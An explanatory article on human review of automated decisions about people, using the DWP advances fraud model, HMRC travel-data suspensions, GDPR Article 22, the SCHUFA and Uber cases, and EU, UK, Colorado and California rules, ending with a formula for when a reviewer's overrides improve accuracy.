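# Human review of automated decisions, and how to judge machine decisions when no human can

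## What human review of automated decisions is, and what it assumes

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check, approve or reverse what software has decided or recommended about someone's case. Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies all use such software. It is usually called an automated decision system, whether it makes the decision itself or only produces the score or recommendation that the decision is based on. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the person who checks its output is the reviewer. Many laws let a machine make decisions about people only if there is a reviewer, and public bodies often cite the reviewer as the main protection against the machine's mistakes. How much protection a reviewer provides depends on what they can know and do.

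### A benefits claim, step by step

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can pay new claimants an advance while they wait for their first payment. It paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. Some people misstate their circumstances to get an advance fraudulently. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the department has used a machine learning model since around 2022 to predict which requests are fraudulent. Two official documents describe the arrangement: a public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and a fairness assessment with the same title, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

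When a claimant asks for an advance, the benefit's computers send the details of the claim to the model. The model, which DWP trained on the recorded outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that the new request is fraudulent. This probability has no effect until someone sets a threshold. Requests that score below the threshold are normally paid the same day, unless another fraud control stops them. Those that score above it go to a DWP employee. Lowering the threshold sends more fraudulent requests to an employee, but it also makes more honest claimants wait.

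The clerk looks at the available information and approves or declines. Approval after a flag typically costs the claimant one day. A claimant whose request the clerk declines can appeal or ask again, and the underlying Universal Credit claim carries on separately. Over three years clerks rejected around 7,000 flagged requests, which directly saved less than £5 million, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

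A flag here means that somebody should take a look. In October 2026, DWP told a member of parliament that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

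The remaining steps are outcome and feedback. Scoring a decision requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare it against. DWP has no separate record of which requests really were fraudulent. Its fairness assessment uses the clerk's verdict instead, counting a referral as correct if the clerk then refused payment. The verdict also becomes training data. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) includes a graphic of the department's fraud checks in which the final step feeds the result of the review back into the algorithm. So if a clerk wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the statistics count the referral as a success for the model, and a later version may learn to flag similar people.

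DWP guards against the most obvious risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It does not show clerks the model's score or tell them that the model sent the case. It also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, which keeps clerks alert and provides a comparison sample. If clerks refused everything in the queue, the refusal rate would be 100% in both groups and the model would look useless. DWP found that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be refused as those in the comparison sample. Since clerks cannot see the scores, they are presumably responding to something in the cases.

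A clerk and a model can agree about a claim because both are reacting to the same harmless detail rather than to fraud. The assessment includes a case where the clerks' disagreement was useful. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but clerks were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's referrals. DWP took the mismatch as evidence that the model was working less well than it should, and undertook to retrain it. If the clerks had also been more suspicious of older people, both rates would have been higher for the older group, and DWP would have counted that as a good result under its method.

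### In, on and over the loop

The clerk who must approve or decline each flagged request is a human in the loop. A human on the loop watches a system that runs by itself, and intervenes when something looks wrong. DWP would have one if an officer monitored the automatic payments and could stop them. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results, as the analysts behind the fairness assessment do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues call roughly this last role "human-in-command" in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025).

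People use these phrases loosely, and "in the loop" can describe both a clerk who makes the decision and a manager who could in theory overrule it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on whether the system would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a necessary step in the process, which they compare to a gate. If it would, and the person can only block or change the decision, then the person corrects the process from outside, like a switch. They illustrate this with an established scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind. If a clerk at a benefits office is absent, a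 request stays undecided under an approval rule, while the machine's answer stands under a veto rule.

The test also shows the limits of DWP's central assurance that a human always intervenes and decides, which the department calls the "ultimate safeguard". This is true when the model's score leads to a refusal, but requests that score low can be paid without a clerk's involvement. Requiring a human decision for refusals is probably the right choice if the worry is harm to claimants, but it means that DWP learns little from review about the fraud its model misses, except from the low-risk cases chosen at random.

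Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from overseeing. A person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, even if they only rubber-stamp the machine's outputs, approving them without independent judgement. An overseer has the preparation and the position to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Baum and Laux conclude that someone well prepared who corrects the system from outside may protect people better than a mandatory signature, which affects how to read the European statutes. Where the front-line clerk has to fill both roles, they suggest that somebody independent should review patterns across many cases.

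Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather not use the metaphor for deployed decision systems. It fits the remote control of machines, where sensors send readings to an operator, who sends commands back. They argue that most decision systems have no such return path and that the phrase mostly serves to reassure. The advances model has a return path of a sort, because clerks' verdicts reach the training data. But the model learns from those verdicts what clerks refuse, not whether the clerks were right.

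### What review is for

Deployers and lawmakers want several things from a reviewer and often don't specify which. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes corrective roles (fixing errors, adjusting for an unusual situation, countering bias) from roles that concern resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. For decisions about people, the most common purposes are accuracy, fairness, a route of appeal, dignity and accountability.

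To improve accuracy, a reviewer must be able to tell right decisions from wrong ones, but how well depends on what the review is meant to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding levels. The lowest is handover, where the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is error detection, where the human must spot individual bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the human also leaves good outputs alone, well enough that human and system together outperform either one alone. Error detection is worth little without some of that restraint, since a clerk who reversed every fraud flag would clear all the honest claimants who had been flagged but also pay all the fraudsters.

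Checking a model for fairness also requires the ability to judge individual claims correctly. Counting can show that the model refers one age group more often than others, but telling whether the high rate reflects prejudice or real fraud requires correct verdicts on those claims. Appeals require the same ability. A second official who has the same file as the first, and no better means of reading it, may reach a different decision but is no more likely to be right.

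Respecting a claimant's dignity doesn't require a reviewer who is better than the software at detecting fraud. The claimant may reasonably want to explain themselves to a person, and a considerate official can listen, though the listening is only for show if the official can never change the result. Accountability requires even less, because a deployer only has to name someone to answer for the decision, and that person may have had no real chance of preventing the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software first warned its human driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver, allegedly watching a phone, bore both the criminal and the civil liability. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame in this way.

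A review process can therefore give people a human to deal with and make someone responsible for the decision without correcting any errors. Evidence that it does one of these three things doesn't show whether it does the others.

### The assumption, in four conditions

For accuracy, fairness and appeals, review works only if the reviewer tends to notice and undo the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies whom Wilson and colleagues quote, calls this "an uninterrogated assumption". It breaks into four conditions:

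1. A standard of correctness exists, so that some fact or rule makes the decision right or wrong.
2. The reviewer can apply that standard to the case, with the evidence and skill available.
3. The reviewer has the time to do so and the authority to change the result.
4. The reviewer does in fact act.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), a paper by philosophers and computer scientists, gives a similar list. It argues that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to authority, and epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation) to the ability to apply the standard. Self-control and fitting intentions together cover whether the person acts. The list has no separate entry for the existence of a standard. This omission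 matters more for decisions about people than for a self-driving car, where everyone agrees what a crash is. Some decisions about people turn on a question of fact, such as whether a claimant lives in the United Kingdom, but whether a prisoner deserves parole is partly a forecast and partly a value judgement, and two careful reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken.

All four conditions must hold at once, and shortfalls multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a standard exists and the reviewer can apply it to 90% of the machine's wrong decisions, has the time and authority to correct 90% of those, and acts on 90% of the remainder. The catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A reviewer who looks adequate on every condition can therefore still leave more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected.

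One condition can fail while the others look sound, as happened at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a scheme in which analysts matched benefit records against Home Office flight data to find claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC began the first large-scale rollout in August 2025. It told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that staff, following guidance, made each decision to suspend a payment. Staff suspended payments on 23,794 claims. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 38% of those claims as fraudulent or incorrect and 59% as eligible.

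A member of staff was involved in every suspension. Staff had the authority to suspend payments and used it, and they had a standard to apply, which was that a claimant must be present and ordinarily resident in the country. But they lacked the information to apply it, and payroll records would have helped most. The flight data recorded intended trips as well as actual ones, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. So could someone who flew out and came home by ferry. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff available, so it judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. When HMRC brought back a simplified version that autumn, it reinstated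 5,327 payments automatically.

The 59% is not a rate of wrong final decisions, because HMRC meant the suspensions to be provisional, pending evidence. It may also include some people who were not eligible. As calls from claimants mounted, HMRC let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the evidence threshold. Even for a benefit that HMRC calls "fairly simple", recorded eligibility depended on how much proof officials were asking for at the time.

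Failures to act have more ordinary causes. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue, stress, automation bias and lack of courage among the human ones. Better jobs might help a little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to want to do the task properly, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests. Managers who are willing to pay for it can also give reviewers more time and authority. None of this helps when reviewers cannot tell whether a decision is right. If the file is misleading, even a conscientious reviewer with enough time and full authority will make mistakes with confidence.

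The deployer then needs another way to judge the decisions. It can wait to see whether the borrower repaid or the claimant really had left the country, if that ever becomes known. It can use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about, such as profit or money saved. The saving that DWP reported from its advances model, less than £5 million over three years, is one such proxy, and wrongly refusing an advance adds exactly as much to it as refusing a fraudulent one. Or the deployer can have a second machine grade the first, but then somebody still has to find out how often the grader is wrong.

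## When the law counts a human as involved

Any law that restricts automated decisions has to settle when a decision stops being automated. Legislators have mostly done this by setting conditions for a human reviewer, who must be present, competent, authorized to change the result and, in one recent set of rules, given enough time. Involving such a person can either exempt the decision from the restrictions or be a remedy that people may claim after the machine has decided about them. An exemption gives the deployer a reason to look for the cheapest reviewer who meets the conditions.

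### The European prohibition and its exit

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

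There are three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same protections.

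The prohibition covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it no longer applies once a human takes a real part in the decision. The GDPR doesn't define how large that part must be. European regulators tried to define it in 2017 guidelines, which the lawyer Levitina (2024) describes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Under the guidelines, meaningful human involvement requires a person who really influences the decision, so an employee who merely applies the machine's output or signs the decision does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must also consider other information. Levitina observes that the GDPR itself sets no quality requirements for that person's decision.

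The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed one way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay and sells its scores to lenders. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

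Had the judges accepted this, nobody could have given OQ a full explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had supposedly decided nothing, while the bank had made the decision but generally would not know how the score was calculated. The court therefore examined each condition of Article 22, which requires a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA plainly did that by machine. On the effect, the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score is itself the automated decision, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

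Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for constitutional law, points out that SCHUFA's legal position depends on the finding of fact about how its customers, the banks, use its score. If bank staff regularly looked beyond it, the same score might not be a decision.

The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anybody invokes it. The organisation that controls the data must be able to show that it complies with data protection principles, so on paper the burden of proof falls on the party that has the evidence. Levitina describes how this can fail when a deployer considers its own reviewers sufficiently involved. It may conclude that Article 22 does not apply and that it therefore need not tell people about the automated part of the decision. People who don't know that a machine was involved have little reason to ask whether the human review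 was real.

The European Commission wants to loosen the rule. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, object to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The list of exceptions would stay much the same, so the change to the contract exception would probably matter most in practice, since a lender could no longer lose a case simply because an employee could have made the decision.

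National governments were less supportive of the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, had dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two will negotiate. The existing wording of Article 22 applies until they agree.

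### Uber and the missing reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the related duty to inform people. It is the second-largest GDPR fine to date. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

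From 2018 to 2022, Uber's systems tracked customer ratings and looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that inflated a fare, or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete them. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), suspected fraud or low ratings led to automatic temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The French regulator, the CNIL, describes the finding in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention". The EDPB reports that Uber has since stopped the violations.

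Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a human always reviewed those cases before any permanent deactivation. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also argues that few people were affected, saying it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021.

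The figure of 126 covers one reason for deactivation in one year, so we can infer little from it about how many drivers the fraud checks suspended between 2018 and 2022. The dispute about permanent deactivations matters more. If Uber can show that people made those decisions, the appeal court will have to examine what those people did, and the case becomes much harder. By the regulator's account, no person took part in those decisions, so it did not need to judge the quality of a review.

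The drivers had a right not to be suspended by software alone, whether or not the software was right about them. A driver who had padded every fare had the same right as one who had taken a detour around a closed road. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected that a computer should not make decisions with such consequences "on its own".

### The AI Act's duty to appoint an overseer

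The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk AI still apply when a human reviews a system's output. They require human oversight of systems used in listed areas, which include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and parts of policing. Systems that do not materially influence decisions are exempt, unless they profile people. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

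The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must enable overseers, as appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

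Article 14 is the only rule discussed here that mentions automation bias by name, and it is significant that lawmakers recognised the problem. But the duty is narrow, and a provider could plausibly meet it with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual. Someone who knows that people tend to trust machines too much can still place too much trust in a particular machine. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the warning changes what overseers do.

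The EU AI Act's most concrete requirement for human oversight applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This protects against one inattentive reviewer, but it helps less if both people are looking at the same blurred photograph, because they may well make the same mistake.

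To show compliance, the provider must document its oversight measures, and for most of the listed uses it assesses its own compliance. The deployer answers to the authorities for its choice of staff. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a statement of how accurate the system is, but only for the system alone, not for the system and its overseer together. On the most generous reading of Article 14, the word "effectively" could eventually fill this gap. Oversight under the article must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a strict regulator could decide that a reviewer who catches nothing is not overseeing effectively. The duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows whether regulators will take this view.

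Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the new dates: 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that already fall under safety law. The official reason was that the technical standards and inspection bodies were not ready. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support it. A regulator will therefore look much more at the training an employer offered than at what the staff learned.

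### Britain after Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new safeguards have applied since February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The statute does not list the reviewer's competence, authority or time as factors to consider.

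EU law prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. UK law now generally allows them, provided the deployer has the safeguards in Article 22C in place. The deployer must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22B still allows solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only under specific conditions.

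The reform has therefore moved most of the protection from before the decision to after it. Deployers now have somewhat less reason to claim falsely that a human was involved, since they can admit that a machine decided. But the protection now depends on people complaining. A claimant who doesn't understand the notice, or is too busy finding money for food, is left with the machine's decision.

The definition of meaningful human involvement leaves unclear whether HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit qualify. Staff with the authority to decide considered each claim, which could count as meaningful involvement, but without payroll records they had little to go on except the flight data, which could be a reason to say it was not. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. Such regulations could fix the problem, or they could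 make a weak form of review legally sufficient.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter approach. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), it calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Its evidence included AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that the committee concluded that "the mere presence" of a human in automated decisions is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

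Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. The committee's proposal covers how a clerk reached a conclusion as well as the clerk's formal position. It would be hard to enforce because the entry in the file is the same whether a reviewer agreed with the machine after careful thought or out of habit. For now, the committee's recommendations are only advice to the government.

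### Two American states

Colorado has gone furthest in specifying what a deployer must prove. On 19 November 2026, its Attorney General adopted rules for the state's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains how they apply to recruitment. If an employer reviews a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a candidate before or during the decision, the rules presume that output materially influenced the outcome, and the decision falls under the law.

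In one example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. An employer whose manager consults only the ranking and picks the first-ranked candidate cannot rebut it this way.

The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the output and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. It can also point to decisions that went against the output. This is much more demanding than the usual assurance that a human made the final call. Like the word "solely" in the GDPR, the rebuttal offers a way out of the rule, but the employer, which keeps the records, has to produce the evidence.

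Once the law applies, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. A candidate who asks for a human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a completed review within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer. The ban keeps the review independent of the machine, but it could also deprive the reviewer of a tool that might have found the error.

None of this has been tried out yet. The rules are adopted but not final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Even then, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and deployers will have 60 days to correct violations. As Staney notes, the presumption settles only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the tool discriminates.

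Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which draws on several law firms' analyses of the text, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, a manager's evaluation, examples of work or interviews with witnesses. A reviewer who cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, must not let the employer use it.

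Unusually, the law tells the reviewer what to do with the case. It also makes rejecting the machine's decision the default when there isn't enough evidence to support it. But evidence corroborates the decision only if it comes from an independent source. Suppose a system flags a warehouse worker because the worker's scanner was idle too often, and the manager's evaluation calls the worker slow. If the manager based that evaluation on the same scanner records, the reviewer has counted one measurement twice.

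SmarterArticles gives a related example from Amazon. In 2018 an Amazon lawyer told federal labour officials that the company's system generated warnings and terminations automatically, without input from supervisors. Amazon later denied that it fired people automatically, and said that supervisors could override the process. It had fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year at a Baltimore warehouse with some 2,500 full-time staff. We can't tell from the existence of an override how many of those cases a supervisor looked at.

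Afterwards, the worker receives a notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of the data. Workers cannot sue under the law, so the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors must bring cases. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, which may be less than a large employer would spend on a careful review.

### The tests side by side

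| Rule | What triggers it | What the human must have or do | Who must show it | What nobody has to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement, including a score that lenders nearly always follow | Authority and competence to change the result; attention to other information | The organisation that decides, or the supplier of a decisive score | How often the reviewer is right |
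| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of AI in a high-risk area or product | Understanding of the system, awareness of automation bias, power to override, competence, training and support | The provider for the design, the deployer for the staff | Whether awareness reduces over-reliance |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks; the statute lists no qualities | The deployer | Whether intervention corrects mistakes |
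| California, SB 947 (from July 2027) | Primary reliance on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output with supporting information | The employer gives notice; public enforcers bring the case | Whether the supporting information is independent of the system |
| Colorado, rules of November 2026 (enforcement on hold) | A score or ranking that the deployer reviewed | Independent analysis, with enough time, authority and expertise | The deployer, against a presumption | Whether departures from the score were improvements |

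Of the four conditions for effective review, these laws deal best with time and authority. Requiring competence covers only part of the ability to recognise a mistake. No rule in the table requires a deployer to show that a correct answer exists or that its reviewers find it. Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and argued that they often assign people functions that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform. According to Crick, he also warned that such policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

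A regulator can read a job description and a training record in an afternoon. To find out whether reviewers improve decisions, it would have to compare results with and without the reviewer on a sample of cases with known correct answers. For many decisions about people, such answers are expensive to obtain or do not exist. It is therefore understandable that legislators have settled for things an inspector can verify. The European Data Protection Supervisor has suggested practical measures to supplement them.

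Where the law considers what reviewers do, it mostly considers how often they disagree with the machine. In the SCHUFA case, near-universal agreement made the score itself count as a decision. In Colorado, a decision against the machine's output helps the employer. Disagreement is a poor measure of quality, though both approaches seem reasonable because a reviewer who never disagrees may well be rubber-stamping.

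In an invented example, a credit score gives the wrong answer for 20 of 1,000 applicants. A perfect reviewer reverses only those 20 decisions. A careless reviewer reverses one decision in ten at random, or 100 in total, of which about 2 were wrong and about 98 were correct. The careless reviewer's catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, is therefore about 10%. The false override rate, the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, is also about 10%. This review raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 116, but the careless reviewer can show a regulator five times as many disagreements with the machine as the perfect reviewer can.

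The SCHUFA test has the same difficulty in reverse. As a score improves, a sensible lender will follow it more often, so it counts more clearly as an automated decision. This is defensible if the purpose is to let people see and challenge what actually determines their loan, but it would make little sense as a way to separate good decisions from bad ones.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

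A right to a human decision need not rest on accuracy, because a hearing can also respect a person's dignity. Thomas Helbing writes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the European rule protects the individual against becoming the "mere object of a machine decision" and is closely connected with human dignity. On this view, an official who listens, gives reasons and could change the outcome has provided something valuable, even if the original decision stands.

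Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), offer a more political version. They argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves. A judge can be put on trial and a benefits officer can lose a job and claim benefits, but software can do neither. They wanted an argument that didn't depend on human accuracy because they expected arguments based on accuracy to weaken as machines improved.

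European law fits this defence only partly. The rights to express a view and to contest a decision suit it well. But the CJEU explained the purpose of Article 22 mainly in terms of risks to people's rights and interests, including discrimination, and safeguards to minimise errors. Those are claims about results, and evidence could count against them. The contract exception also fits poorly, because if being judged by a machine degrades a person, it is strange that a lender may use one whenever a contract makes it necessary. The consent exception is easier to defend, because people may waive a hearing.

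A hearing requires the affected person and the official to communicate in some way. The human intervention that people can request under the GDPR, the British safeguards and the Colorado review all allow for this. But an employee who approves a refusal before it goes out will often never hear from the applicant, who may not know that the employee exists. Dignity is therefore little reason to require this kind of review, and so is accountability, which only requires a named person. The main remaining reason for the employee to read the file is that they might find mistakes, and experiments are needed to show whether reviewers do.

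In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision from the state. Huq considers three possible grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient: the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines decide without adequate reasoning or attention to the individual, and the harm that automated decisions may do to wider society, for instance by concentrating power. Huq argues that concerns about accuracy and reasoning have better remedies than a human decision-maker, and that putting a person in charge does not remove the imbalance of power between the state and those it classifies. Huq tentatively suggests that the evidence favours a different right, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

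In statistics, a score is well calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, about 20% of the people given a 20% chance of default should default. Judging decisions by calibration would shift attention from the reviewer's job description to the machine's results, which the laws in the table address least. Huq's case is strongest against the silent reviewer, because an accurate and tested score may protect an applicant better than a signature the applicant never hears about.

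Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, though. If 5% of all borrowers default, a model that gives every applicant a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. Calibration also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for refusal, which depends on how bad it is to turn away a good borrower compared with lending to a bad one. A right to a good machine decision would therefore have to cover how well the score separates people and who chose the threshold, as well as whether its percentages match actual outcomes.

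Huq's alternative also overlooks a way that hearings can improve accuracy. A driver whom software suspends for taking a detour may know that the road was closed. Even a well-calibrated score cannot reflect a fact that nobody has entered, and often only the person affected knows it. This is a reason to hear from people after a machine has decided against them, but a much weaker reason to have a reviewer who sees only the file that the machine has already processed.

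Anyone trying to enforce a right to a well-calibrated decision would also need the deployer's figures. OQ could not even find out how SCHUFA weighted the facts about her. If a lender follows the score and refuses the loan, no repayment record exists to show whether the prediction was right.

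## Whether a reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer can remove mistakes by reversing decisions the machine got wrong, but adds mistakes by reversing decisions it got right. For yes/no decisions, where reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one, a short formula shows which effect is larger.

### When an override adds accuracy

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of its decisions that are correct. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The machine gets a share 1 − *a* of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects *c* of those. It gets a share *a* right, and the reviewer spoils *f* of those. Review therefore adds accuracy only if

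*c*(1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 90% of them right, and its reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 40 errors but creates 45, because the 40% applies to only 100 decisions and the 5% applies to 900. If the deployer then buys a machine that is right 99% of the time and keeps the same reviewer, with the same rates, the reviewer fixes 4 errors and creates about 50, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to reverse.

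| Machine's accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 40% | 5% | 4 | about 50 | about 94.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 60% | 2% | 6 | about 20 | about 97.6% |

The reviewer in the last two rows has better information, which raises the catch rate and lowers the false override rate. This reviewer clearly reduces mistakes with the first machine but still adds mistakes with the second. Rearranging the formula gives a break-even accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *f*), above which the deployer would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer. It is about 89% for the first reviewer and 97% for the better-informed one. For someone who overrides at random, it is 50%.

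The formula counts all errors equally, but deployers often shouldn't. In the first row, review is still worthwhile if the 40 errors it fixes would do more harm in total than the 45 it creates, for instance if the fixes mostly help honest claimants and the new errors mostly let through small frauds.

Whether a reviewer can catch mistakes also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a model flags 50 claims, 15 of them fraudulent. The model is right about 96% of all claims but only 30% of the flagged ones. If a clerk reviews only the flagged claims, even fairly careless scepticism will reduce the number of errors. Deployers who quote only a system's overall accuracy can therefore make review look less useful than it is.

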